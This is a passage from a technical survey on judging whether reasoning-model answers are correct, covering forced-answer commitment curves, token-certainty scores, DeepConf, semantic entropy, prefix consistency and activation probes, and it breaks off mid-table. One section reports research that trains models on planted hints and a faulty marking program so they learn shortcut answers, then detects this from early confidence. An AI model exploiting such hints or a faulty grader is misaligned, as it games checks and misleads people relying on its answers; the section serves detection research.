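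It is impossible to know which change in the forced answer is the last until the trace ends. Datta and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether the current forced answer would match the final one, and stopped the trace when the probe's score was high enough. On multiple-choice questions, this saved 483 tokens and lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. Stopping at random points saved 513 tokens but lowered accuracy by 4.5 points.

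Their results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, show most clearly that commitment is different from correctness. Accuracy was 5.2%, but the forced answer never changed in 39.2% of traces. If both figures cover the same traces, at least 34% of traces had the same wrong answer from start to finish, and at most about 13% of the answers that never changed were right. Early commitment is common on easy questions, but it also occurs on very hard ones.

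#### The largest rise in confidence

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, also forced an answer after every sentence, but they looked for the sentence with the largest rise in confidence:

i* = the i for which pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁ is largest,

where pᵢ is the confidence after sentence i, based on the first token of the answer.

The largest-rise rule can give a different result from the last-change rule. In the earlier example with three cuts, the forced answer was always A, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.85 and 0.97. The last-change rule puts commitment before the first cut because the answer never changed, while the largest-rise rule puts it at the middle cut.

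In mathematics traces from gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so confidence usually jumped instead of building gradually. In many traces, the jump came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning tokens for a Gemma 4 model and after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. Scalena and colleagues conclude that model family matters more than task difficulty, whereas Boppana and colleagues found that difficulty had a large effect.

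The choice of traces may explain part of this disagreement. Scalena and colleagues excluded every trace where the model was already right without reasoning, which would remove many of the recall questions behind the other result. They also required the reasoning to raise the probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5. This suits a study of how reasoning produces an answer, but it removes most of the cases in which a model commits to a wrong one, so their results can't show how common those cases are.

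To test whether the text after the jump still matters, they changed some of the numbers in traces from AIME and forced a new answer:

| Share of numbers changed | Answer kept, changes before the jump | Answer kept, changes after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The later text matters less, though the comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. In the "after" condition the model could still read the intact reasoning from before the jump, while in the "before" condition it had only the damaged part. The researchers call the later reasoning "epiphenomenal", meaning it has little or no effect on the answer. That description seems too strong, because heavy damage to the later reasoning changed the answer in 28% of runs.

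### Why confidence can rise without accuracy

Once the model's own argument in the prefix has reached a conclusion, the model is likely to repeat it as the answer. If the text says "so the length is 3 inches", the model will give 3 a high probability even if the length is 2. The probability then mostly reflects how well the answer fits the text before it.

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, studied this in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They measured confidence as the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. To see how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, they used the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how quickly the error rate falls as the least confident answers are removed. It is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for a random one. On MathVista, a set of mathematics questions about images, an 8-billion-parameter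 Qwen model gave these results:

| Version | Accuracy | Prediction rejection ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 63.6% | 0.432 |
| Prompted to reason | 70.4% | 0.219 |
| Trained to reason | 80.3% | 0.011 |

The model that was right most often had confidence scores that were almost useless for finding its mistakes.

Welch and colleagues also report that confidence rose at nearly the same rate over the trace for right and wrong answers. An equal average rise can still leave right answers ranked above wrong ones, but the ranking can worsen if individual answers rise by different amounts for reasons unrelated to correctness. Suppose two right answers go from 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.9 each, and two wrong ones go from 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.95 and 0.25. Both pairs rise by 0.2 on average, but AUROC falls from 1 to 0.5.

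#### Removing the answer from the reasoning

If the written conclusion causes the inflated confidence, hiding it should make confidence a better guide to correctness. Welch and colleagues took 3,900 traces in which the model's answer appeared in its reasoning, replaced every mention of the answer with a mask, and computed the probability of the same answer again. This left the answers and their accuracy unchanged. The prediction rejection ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 the model got without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210.

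Masking exact mentions leaves other clues, such as a rejected alternative or a calculation with only one possible result. On MathVista, masking random tokens substantially disrupted the ordering, so the test is harder to interpret for mathematics, where removing a number can break the argument.

Longer reasoning traces went with lower confidence, which is evidence against the idea that longer reasoning inflates confidence. Confidence was higher when the trace mentioned the answer more often, even among wrong answers.

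They report that the effect becomes extreme when a model repeatedly reasons and answers in the same conversation. Deleting each forced answer before the model continues avoids this, but it leaves the conclusions the model has written in the trace.

Images may make the problem worse, because a model can misread a picture early on and then reason consistently from the mistake, with nothing in its later text to reveal the error. The loss was much smaller on exam questions presented as images than on MathVista. On those exam questions, the reasoning-trained model's ratio was 0.357, compared with 0.450 without reasoning. High confidence after reasoning is therefore still some evidence of correctness in some settings.

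### Early confidence as a sign of a shortcut

A model can also commit to an answer early because it got the answer from something other than the problem. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses early confidence to detect this. The method forces an answer after each reasoning step, measures how concentrated the next-token probabilities are, and computes the area under the resulting curve, which is larger when confidence is high from the start than when it rises at the end.

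They created shortcuts in three ways:

- They told the model that "a Stanford professor" thought the answer was a particular one, and gave the gold answer.
- They disguised the gold answer as the question's number, and trained a model on such questions until it learned to use the number.
- They trained a model with a faulty marking program, which for mathematics also accepted any answer divisible by 5.

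In the two settings with hints, a trace counts as a shortcut if the model is right with the hint and wrong without it. In the setting with the faulty marking program, its answer has to pass the faulty check and fail the proper one.

For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, the area under the curve separated shortcut traces from faithful ones with an AUROC of 0.784 for the professor's hint and 0.874 for the disguised hint. The paper gives both 0.904 and 0.928 for the faulty marking program. On questions about code, where answers are longer, the AUROC ranged from 0.637 to 0.774.

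These AUROCs don't measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Confidence rises early in all three settings, even though the shortcut answers are right with the hints and wrong with the faulty marking program. Zhang and colleagues also measured the probability of the gold answer instead of the concentration of the model's own answers. This scored 0.947 with the disguised hint but only 0.100 with the faulty marking program, where the model committed early to a different answer.

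The team's math tests used difficult problems, which a model without a shortcut would usually have to work through. On easier questions, early confidence is much weaker evidence of a shortcut. In Boppana and colleagues' MMLU results, 41% of DeepSeek-R1's traces had high probe confidence from start to finish, even though the questions contained no planted shortcuts. A detector that flagged every such trace would mostly flag cases where the model recalled a fact.

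### Stable answers that are wrong

*Prune to Probe* (Qi and Jiang, 2026) tests commitment by interfering with the network after the model has stated an answer but is still writing. The method briefly switches off a small set of activations that earlier tests had linked to continued reasoning, and checks whether this makes the end-of-reasoning marker more likely than switching off random activations does. A strong response suggests that the model is ready to stop. The method then either returns the stated answer or lets the model continue from its unaltered state.

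All 86 of the answers the method accepted on a set of competition mathematics problems were right, but this does not show that it detects correctness. On the MMLU-Pro exam questions, a stricter version of the method, run on a smaller model, accepted 190 answers, and 71 of them were wrong. The strength of the response separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.502, which is about chance. Qi and Jiang say that a stable decision can be incorrect and that nobody should use the response on its own to verify an answer.

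Even so, stopping early did no measurable harm, because most of the 71 wrong answers would have stayed wrong with full reasoning. It saved only 2.6% of reasoning tokens on mathematics and 1.1% on MMLU-Pro.

The exam version also tests forced-answer confidence directly. Before accepting an answer, it forces the model to choose an option and requires that option's logit to be at least 6 higher than any other's. The chosen option is then at least e⁶, or about 400, times as probable as its nearest rival, which gives it a probability of at least 0.978 among ten options. Only 119 of the 190 accepted answers (63%) were right, so confidence can be much higher than accuracy. The 63% figure doesn't describe the model's confident answers in general, because the accepted answers also had to pass several other checks.

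### Which studies measured correctness

| Study | What the signal is compared with | Use of gold answers | Pooled or within-question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boppana and colleagues | The model's final answer | Overall accuracy in the early-exit test | Neither |
| Datta and colleagues | The model's final answer | Overall accuracy, with and without early stopping | Neither |
| Scalena and colleagues | The model's final answer | Choosing traces, and overall accuracy in an early-exit test | Neither |
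| Welch and colleagues | Whether the answer is right | Marking every answer | Pooled |
| Zhang and colleagues | Whether the model took a shortcut | Creating hints and defining shortcuts | Pooled, shortcut against faithful |
| Qi and Jiang | Whether the answer is right | Marking every answer | Pooled |

None of them reports a within-question AUROC for correctness, so any separation of right answers from wrong ones could come mostly from differences between easy and hard questions. Scalena and colleagues sampled 8 or 16 attempts per question, which would allow right and wrong answers to the same question to be compared, but they selected traces in a way that removed most of the wrong answers.

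### What the shape of a confidence curve supports

When confidence is high from the first cuts and the forced answer stays the same, the model will probably finish on that answer. Stopping early is then reasonable if similar questions rarely show late changes like the one in the Python example. But this pattern isn't enough reason to trust the answer, because the model may remember the fact, hold a confident misconception, or have picked up a hint in the prompt, and all three can produce the same curve. Estimating the chance that the answer is right requires gold answers to similar questions, because early commitment usually accompanies a correct answer on an easy exam, but on Humanity's Last Exam the answers the model committed to early were wrong at least 87% of the time.

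A late rise in forced-answer confidence suggests that the answer depended on something the model wrote, and that the question took this model some work on this attempt. Token counts show the amount of work more clearly than percentages, since halfway through a trace can mean 150 tokens or 3,000. The rise is weak evidence of correctness, because a model can become confident at the same point whether it has just found the solution or just made a mistake.

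Other curves never settle. The definitions of commitment above don't identify them well, because a trace with a changing answer still has a last change, even if it comes in the final sentence, and a largest rise, however small. Identifying them also requires a minimum confidence, such as the 95% in the early-exit test. If a trace ends without reaching it and the forced answer is still changing, the final answer depends partly on where the model happened to stop. That is a good reason to sample more attempts or try a stronger model, though the last answer may still be right. The readout is worth checking first, because a confident model can look undecided if it splits its probability between equivalent answers such as "1/2" and "0.5".

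## Token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers

Forcing an answer requires cutting the trace and adding text to it. In ordinary reasoning, a model already assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at every step, and these can be turned into a score with almost no extra computation. Another approach instead checks whether several attempts at the same question reach the same answer. Most of these scores need no training, though two methods described below train on gold answers.

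### Certainty at a single token

Let p₀ ≥ p₁ ≥ … ≥ pₖ₋₁ be the probabilities of the k most likely next tokens, where k is usually 20. Zhou and colleagues compare four measures of how concentrated these probabilities are:

- Top-token log-probability: ln p₀
- Negative entropy: Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ
- Self-certainty: −(1/k) Σ ln pⱼ
- Logit gap: ln p₀ − ln pₖ₋₁, which equals the difference between the two tokens' logits

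A higher value means more certainty on all four. Suppose k is 4 and a model gives these probabilities at two points in a trace:

| | Clear favourite | Two-way tie |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.80, 0.10, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.500, 0.498, 0.001, 0.001 |
| Top-token log-probability | −0.22 | −0.69 |
| Negative entropy | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| Self-certainty | 2.14 | 3.80 |
| Logit gap | 3.00 | 6.21 |

For the clear favourite, self-certainty is (0.22 + 2.30 + 2.81 + 3.22)/4 = 2.14. The measures rank the two cases differently. Top-token probability is higher for the clear favourite and entropy is the same for both, but self-certainty and the logit gap are much higher for the tie. Self-certainty gives every token on the list equal weight, so it mostly measures how low the probabilities of the unlikely tokens are. It can be high even when the probability is split between two tokens, as long as all the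 others have very little.

Self-certainty comes from Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*. Their original version covers the whole vocabulary of V tokens and measures the distance from a uniform distribution:

−(1/V) Σ ln(V × pⱼ).

Self-certainty is 0 when every token is equally likely. On competition mathematics, correct answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had higher self-certainty on average than incorrect ones. Perplexity, which depends only on the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, didn't clearly separate correct answers from incorrect ones, and it favoured responses that never gave an answer.

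Zhou and colleagues tested all four measures on attempts at the same question, averaging each measure over the whole response. Across five models and three datasets, within-question AUROC averaged 0.615 for self-certainty and for the logit gap, and 0.53 for the other two. Even the two better measures therefore ranked a correct attempt above an incorrect one only about three times in five.

One reason may be that certainty partly reflects the kind of text a model is writing. Zhou and colleagues found that digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation have higher certainty than ordinary words. When a word takes several tokens, the later ones also have higher certainty than the first, because the beginning of a word narrows down the rest. An attempt with more notation can therefore score higher without being more likely to be right. Leaving those later tokens out of the score didn't consistently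 help.

### From tokens to a score for the trace

As with long answers, averaging over a whole trace can hide the few uncertain tokens. Suppose two traces have 100 tokens each, and 90 tokens in each trace have a probability of 0.99. The other ten have a probability of 0.70 in one trace and 0.40 in the other. The averages are 0.961 and 0.931, which are hard to tell apart. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) averages only the least likely 10% of tokens, which would give 0.70 and 0.40.

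DeepConf, the method of Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, looks for longer stretches of low certainty. It computes self-certainty at each token from the top k probabilities and then summarises the trace in one of four ways:

- The average over the whole trace.
- The average over the tail, meaning the last 2,048 tokens.
- The lowest average in any window of, for example, 2,048 consecutive tokens.
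- The mean of the lowest 10% of these window averages.

For example, suppose a 20,000-token trace has a certainty of 12 everywhere except for a 2,048-token stretch in the middle, where it is 6. The whole-trace average is 11.4 and the tail average is 12, so neither shows much of the drop. The lowest window scores 6, and the mean of the lowest 10% of windows is a little over 7. The best summary depends on where the important mistakes tend to occur.

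#### Weighting votes and discarding attempts

DeepConf uses these scores to choose among many attempts at one question. It can weight each attempt's vote by its score, discard the attempts with the lowest scores, or do both. Fu and colleagues tested this with 512 attempts per question. These are four of their results on AIME and HMMT, another mathematics competition:

| Model and questions | One attempt | Majority vote | Vote weighted by whole-trace average | Weighted vote among the top 10% by tail average |
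|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 71.7% | 80.1% | 80.0% | 80.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Weighting votes by the whole-trace average made almost no difference, because a score can rank attempts perfectly and still not change which answer wins. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, four of five attempts give the same wrong answer and score 1 each, and the only right attempt scores 2, so the wrong answer wins by 4 to 2. Weights that differ by a few percent can change the result only when the vote is very close.

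Discarding attempts has a larger effect, which can be good or bad. HMMT has only 30 problems, so DeepSeek-8B's gain of 14 points is about four problems, and GPT-OSS-120B's loss of 4 points is about one. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to high confidence in wrong answers and suggest keeping 90% of the attempts as a safer setting.

DeepConf can also stop low-confidence attempts early. It completes 16 attempts at a question, finds the lowest-window score that separates the top 10% from the rest, and abandons any later attempt as soon as its current window scores below that threshold. It stops sampling once one answer has 95% of the weighted vote. Neither stopping rule needs gold answers. Compared with a majority vote over 512 attempts, DeepConf used 44% to 85% fewer tokens on four mathematics competitions, and accuracy changed by −0.9 to +7.8 points.

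### Using the shape of the confidence curve

An average discards the order in which certainty rose and fell. Two studies keep some of that information by training a classifier on it. Both methods need gold answers to train the classifier but not to apply it.

*Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and Ran, 2026) uses a small neural network that takes as input only the self-certainty values of the last 2,048 tokens, in order, and not the text of the question, reasoning or answer. Correct and incorrect traces form more distinct clusters in the network's internal representation, the "geometry" of the title, than in the raw values.

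A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model produced the traces by attempting each question 128 times. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics), and the science and mathematics subjects in MMLU, with 1,200 from each source. The network trained on 600 questions from each source, and the final test used 300 others. Liu and colleagues plot the AUROCs without stating their values, but in the plots the network ranks traces better than DeepConf's tail average at every length tested, from the last 4 tokens to the last 2,048.

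The benefit for choosing answers was small:

| Method, with 128 attempts per question | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 93.3% | 94.7% | 81.7% |
| Top 10% by tail average | 92.3% | 93.7% | 74.7% |
| Vote weighted by the network's score | 94.1% | 94.9% | 82.4% |

With 300 test questions, the network answered about two more questions correctly than a majority vote on GSM8K, one more on MATH and two more on MMLU. Keeping only the top 10% of attempts did worse than the majority vote on all three benchmarks, perhaps because it left about 13 attempts in the vote, compared with about 51 in DeepConf's own tests.

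The network also barely beat chance on ReClor, a set of multiple-choice logic questions with plausible wrong options, when the traces came from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. It did much better on traces from a 7-billion-parameter model. A small model's confidence curve can apparently be equally smooth whichever option it chooses.

#### Slope and linearity

Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, describe the curve with a few simple features instead. They compute three kinds of uncertainty at every token:

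- The entropy of the next-token distribution.
- p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the token the model chose. This is highest when p is 0.5, so it identifies the two-way tie that self-certainty misses.
- How much the token's probability would shift if the model's parameters changed slightly, which they interpret as a sign of how well the training data supports the prediction.

They repeat all three for the model's eventual answer, which gives six curves per trace. From each curve they take the average over the first quarter, the middle half and the last quarter, the slope of a straight line fitted to the curve, and r², which measures how closely the curve follows that line. A logistic regression then predicts correctness from the 30 features. The table compares its AUROC with that of self-certainty on GSM8K and on ProntoQA, a set of small logic puzzles:

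| Model | GSM8K, curve features | GSM8K, self-certainty | ProntoQA, curve features | ProntoQA, self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.783 | 0.491 | 0.799 | 0.566 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 0.758 | 0.566 | 0.550 | 0.549 |
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5B) | 0.807 | 0.689 | 0.519 | 0.565 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (1.5B) | 0.786 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 3 (0.6B) | 0.727 | 0.728 | 0.657 | 0.611 |

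The curve features did much better than self-certainty on GSM8K for most models, but the comparison favours them because their regression trained on gold answers from the same dataset and self-certainty used none. On ProntoQA, the features were close to chance for two of the five models.

Incorrect traces mostly had higher uncertainty throughout, and it usually fell less as the reasoning went on. The role of linearity is less clear. In the abstract, the decline in correct traces is steeper and less linear, while in the discussion, a steeper and more linear slope indicates an incorrect trace. The detailed results suggest that the direction depends on the model, since correct traces were more linear for Llama 3.1 and incorrect ones were more linear for the reasoning models. A classifier trained on one model could therefore give wrong results on another.

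These AUROCs also don't measure how well the features separate correct from incorrect attempts at the same question. Grünefeld and colleagues always had the model choose its most likely token, which produces only one trace per question, so every comparison is between different questions. The features may reflect how hard a question is rather than whether an attempt failed.

### Agreement between attempts

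If a model makes N attempts at a question, the simplest measure of agreement is the majority share:

majority share = (number of attempts that give the most common answer) / N.

Suppose a model attempts a question ten times and answers 12 in six attempts, 15 in three and 20 in one. The majority share, 0.6, is a score for the question. Each attempt can also have its own score, the share of the ten attempts that give the same answer. The attempts that answer 12 each score 0.6, those that answer 15 each score 0.3, and the one that answers 20 scores 0.1.

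How well these individual scores work on a question depends on whether the majority answer is right. If 12 is correct, every correct attempt outscores every incorrect one, and within-question AUROC is 1. If 15 is correct, pairing the 3 correct attempts with the 7 incorrect ones gives 21 pairs. The correct attempt scores higher only in the three pairs with the answer 20, so AUROC falls to 3/21, or 0.14, much worse than the 0.5 expected by chance.

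Kang and colleagues found that majority voting beat picking the single attempt with the highest self-certainty on mathematics problems. They therefore combined the two by ranking the N attempts by certainty and giving the attempt at rank r

(N − r + 1)ᵖ

votes, where p sets how much the ranking matters. With five attempts and p = 1, the votes are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. An answer at ranks 1 and 3 gets 8 votes and beats an answer at ranks 2, 4 and 5, which gets 7, even though it would lose a plain vote by 2 to 3. Setting p to 0 restores the plain vote, and a very large p leaves the decision to the top-ranked attempt.

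#### Semantic entropy

Counting votes is easy when answers are numbers or option letters. With sentences, a model can give the same answer in different words and appear to disagree with itself. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, group answers by meaning before measuring their spread:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c),

where p(c) is the total probability of all the answers with meaning c. Suppose someone asks a model which planet has the shortest year and gets these five answers:

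| Answer | Group |
|---|---|
| Mercury | 1 |
| It's Mercury | 1 |
| The planet Mercury | 1 |
| Mercury has the shortest year | 1 |
| Venus | 2 |

If each answer counts equally, the entropy over the five different wordings is ln 5, or 1.61. The entropy over the two meanings is −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.50, which better describes how unsure the model is. Kuhn and colleagues instead weight each answer by the probability the model gives it.

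Two answers are counted as having the same meaning only if a smaller language model finds that each implies the other in the context of the question. This test agreed with human judgement on 92.7% of pairs from one dataset and 95.5% from another. Extra detail can put answers that agree into different groups. If one of the answers had been "Mercury, whose year lasts 88 days", plain "Mercury" would not imply it, and it would form a third group. The entropy would then rise to 0.95, even though the answers would name each planet as often as before.

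Semantic entropy predicted accuracy better than ordinary entropy on two sets of factual questions, and it required no training on gold answers. Because it gives one value per question, it can't help choose between attempts. For mathematics, where answers are easy to group, it adds little to the majority share except information about how the minority answers are divided.

### Regenerating the end of a trace

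Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, test agreement within a single attempt. They keep the first 75% of a finished trace, let the model write a new ending, and check whether the answer recurs. Unlike a forced answer, this gives the model as much room as it likes to finish its reasoning. The prefix consistency of answer a is

c(a) = (number of times a appears in the two answers) / 2,

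so the original answer scores 1 if it recurs and 0.5 if it doesn't.

The score is useful because right answers recur more often than wrong ones. With GPT-OSS-120B on a set of olympiad-level science questions, right answers recurred 66.0% of the time and wrong ones 22.3%. On AIME 2025, the same model's right answers recurred 95.5% of the time and its wrong ones 61.7%. Iwase and colleagues don't establish why, but one plausible reason is that a mistake made after the cut may not happen again. A mistake made before the cut stays in the prefix and can lead to the same wrong answer.

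Within-question AUROC follows directly from these two rates. If r_C is the rate for correct attempts and r_W the rate for wrong ones, a correct attempt wins a comparison when its answer recurs and the other's doesn't. Counting ties as half gives

AUROC = ½ + (r_C − r_W)/2.

For the science questions, that is 0.5 + (0.660 − 0.223)/2 = 0.72.

Iwase and colleagues compared prefix consistency with other scores on five models and four benchmarks. P(True) in the table is the probability a model gives to the word "True" when asked whether its answer is correct, and stated confidence is a number from 0 to 100 that the model writes. These are within-question AUROCs, averaged over the four benchmarks:

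| Model | Prefix consistency | Self-certainty | DeepConf, lowest 10% of windows | DeepConf, tail | P(True) | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Nemotron3-30B | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Nemotron2-9B | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Ministral3-14B | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

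Prefix consistency was best in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The tail average beat it for GPT-OSS-120B on two mathematics competitions, and P(True) beat it for Nemotron2-9B on three of the four benchmarks.

For Ministral3-14B, all the token-based scores have AUROCs well below 0.5, which means that the model's wrong attempts tended to score as more certain than its right ones. Reversing the scores would make them useful, but nobody would know to do that without gold answers. Using these scores without labels therefore requires assuming that more certain answers are more likely to be correct, which can be false for a particular model.

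#### Rescuing a right answer from the minority

Iwase and colleagues also use prefix consistency to weight votes. In one version, an answer that recurs gets a full vote, and one that appears only once in the pair gets an eighth. This weighting can pick the right answer even when most attempts are wrong.

To see how, suppose a question has only one tempting wrong answer, and the model's pass rate is π. When an attempt and its regeneration disagree, both answers get the same weight and cancel out. The vote therefore depends on the pairs that agree, and with enough attempts the right answer wins if

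π × r_C > (1 − π) × r_W.

At the average rates for the science questions, this happens whenever the pass rate is above about 25%, compared with 50% for an ordinary majority vote. But a question with an unusually tempting wrong answer can have a much higher r_W.

### What each score costs

Suppose a model's traces are 20,000 tokens long, and its attempts are independent:

| Score | Extra tokens written | What it needs |
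|---|---|---|
| Averages of token certainty | None | Probabilities of the top tokens |
| Liu and colleagues' network | None | The same, and gold answers for training |
| Grünefeld and colleagues' features | None, but extra computation at every token | Access to the model's parameters, and gold answers for training |
| Majority share, 10 attempts | 180,000 | Answers that are easy to compare |
| Semantic entropy, 10 attempts | 180,000 | A second model to compare meanings |
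| Prefix consistency, one attempt | About 5,000 | A visible trace that the model can continue |

The figure for prefix consistency holds if the new ending is as long as the old one. The method doesn't work with the many commercial models that hide their reasoning or show only a summary.

Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples are often enough to estimate semantic entropy. Their answers were short, so sampling took little compute. Checking which of ten answers share a meaning takes at most 45 pairwise comparisons, which a small model can do quickly. With a reasoning model, almost all of the compute goes to generating the traces.

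Voting over hundreds of attempts takes far more compute. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B wrote 323 million tokens for a majority vote over 512 attempts at each question, and DeepConf's early stopping reduced this to 49 million. Prefix consistency nearly matched the accuracy of a large majority vote with 4.6 times fewer tokens in the median case and 21 times fewer in the best case, counting the regenerated endings. It did worse than plain voting for Nemotron3-30B on AIME 2025, where single attempts were already right 90% of the time.

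### A confident false majority

All of these scores come from the model's own behaviour, so they can all be misleading when the model keeps making the same mistake. Suppose the question is how many ways five people can sit at a round table if rotations and mirror images count as the same seating. Allowing for rotations leaves 4! = 24 seatings, and allowing for mirror images halves that, so the gold answer is 12. A model that tends to forget the mirror images makes ten attempts, answering 24 in eight of them and 12 in the other two.

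The majority share is 0.8 and the semantic entropy is 0.50, the same as in the Mercury example, where the majority was right. Both scores depend only on how many attempts gave each answer, so they would be the same whichever answer was correct.

Token certainty may not help either. Forgetting a condition doesn't make the arithmetic harder, so a model that forgets one can still write "4! = 24" with great certainty. Suppose token certainty is slightly higher in the two right attempts, which score 14 each, than in the eight wrong ones, which score 13 each. The wrong answer still wins the weighted vote by 104 to 28. Keeping only the top 20% of attempts would select the right answer here, but if the scores were reversed, it would remove the right answer.

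Prefix consistency fails on this question even at the favourable rates from the science benchmark, because 0.2 × 0.660 (0.13) is less than 0.8 × 0.223 (0.18). The real gap would probably be wider, because if the model overlooks the mirror images when it first reads the question, the mistake is already in the prefix and most new endings will repeat it.

When a model gives the same wrong answer on most attempts, taking the majority answer from more attempts makes the result worse. If a single attempt is right 20% of the time, a majority of five attempts is right only about 6% of the time. The wrong answer also looks more trustworthy with more attempts, because an 80% share of 500 attempts seems like stronger evidence than an 80% share of ten.

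Detecting this kind of mistake requires evidence beyond the model's repeated attempts. A second model may not make the same mistake, though models trained on similar data often might. Rewording the question could also make the missed condition more prominent.

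## Probes trained on the model's activations

The model in the seating example gives the wrong answer, 24, with high agreement and high certainty, so scores based on its output don't reveal the mistake. The output contains only part of what the network computes. Every token passes through dozens of layers, and each layer turns it into a new list of numbers, called activations or a hidden state. A probe uses some of these numbers to estimate whether an answer is right, and training the probe doesn't change the language model.

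### From activations to a probability

Llama-3.1-8B has 33 hidden states for each token, one from the input and one from each of its 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers in each. A trace of 1,000 tokens therefore produces about 135 million numbers, and whoever builds a probe has to choose which to use:

- **Layer.** Many probes read a single layer, either near the middle of the network or at the end.
- **Token positions.** The last token of a prefix is a common choice, because the network lets each token draw on all the tokens before it.
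- **Pooling.** A probe that reads several tokens has to combine them. It can average their activations or, like Boppana and colleagues' attention probes, learn to weight them.

The result is one vector, h. The simplest probe turns it into a probability with the same function σ that item response theory uses:

p = σ(w·h + b),

where w contains one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Suppose h is (0.5, −1.2, 2.0), w is (1.0, 0.5, 0.8) and b is −0.9. The weighted sum is 0.5 − 0.6 + 1.6 = 1.5, adding b gives 0.6, and σ(0.6) is 0.65.

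Training starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss

−y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p),

where the label y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the example, the loss is 0.44 if the answer is right and 1.04 if it is wrong. If it is right, a training step adds a small multiple of (1 − p)h to the weights and the same multiple of (1 − p) to b. With a multiple of 0.1, the same activations would then get a score of 0.70.

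All the attempts at a question, and all the prefixes cut from them, need to stay on the same side of the train/test split, so that the probe is tested on questions it wasn't trained on. Traces for the same question contain the same names and numbers, which makes the question easy to recognise from their activations. If nine of ten attempts at a question are right and the probe trains on eight of the ten, it can score the other two well just by learning that the model usually answers this question correctly.

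### Reading the activations after an answer

Reasoning models often state an answer, check it and then state another. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to judge these intermediate answers. They used six open-weight reasoning models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and four sets of questions: GSM8K, MATH, AIME and KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic questions. They prepared each trace in four steps:

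1. Divide the trace into paragraphs, and start a new chunk at each paragraph that contains a phrase such as "wait", "double-check" or "another way".
2. Have another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, find the answer in each chunk and compare it with the gold answer.
3. Merge each chunk that has no answer with the nearest chunk that has one.
4. Save the last layer's activations at the last token of each chunk, and label them right or wrong.

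Most intermediate answers from the stronger models were right, so training weighted right and wrong answers differently to correct for the imbalance. The team tried linear probes like the one above and probes with a small hidden layer, then took the ten that did best on validation data and chose the smallest. The chosen probe was linear in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset.

The training and validation data were split randomly by chunk, so chunks from one question could end up in both sets. This may have favoured settings that help a probe memorise questions. The test questions were separate, so the final scores don't have this problem.

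These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model:

| Questions | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier score | Answers that were right | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 71% | 0.21 |
| MATH | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 70% | 0.21 |
| AIME | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 12% | 0.10 |
| KnowLogic | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 45% | 0.25 |

The last two columns are approximations derived from the accuracy, precision and recall that the paper reports. A constant forecast gives every answer the same probability, equal to the share of answers that were correct. The probe is clearly better than this forecast on MATH. On AIME, it ranks answers well, but its probabilities are no more accurate than a constant forecast of 12%.

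Zhang and colleagues summarise their results slightly too favourably, as AUROCs above 0.7 and calibration errors below 0.1. Their tables include an AUROC of 0.67 and calibration errors of up to 0.14. Probes generally worked better on larger models. The probe for a 32-billion-parameter model had an AUROC above 0.9 on AIME, but it was tested on 104 intermediate answers to just 25 questions.

All these AUROCs are pooled across questions, so they don't show whether a probe can distinguish a right attempt from a wrong one at the same question.

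#### Moving a probe to other questions

Zhang and colleagues also tested each probe on the other datasets. For the same Llama-based model, the AUROCs were as follows, with calibration errors in brackets:

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
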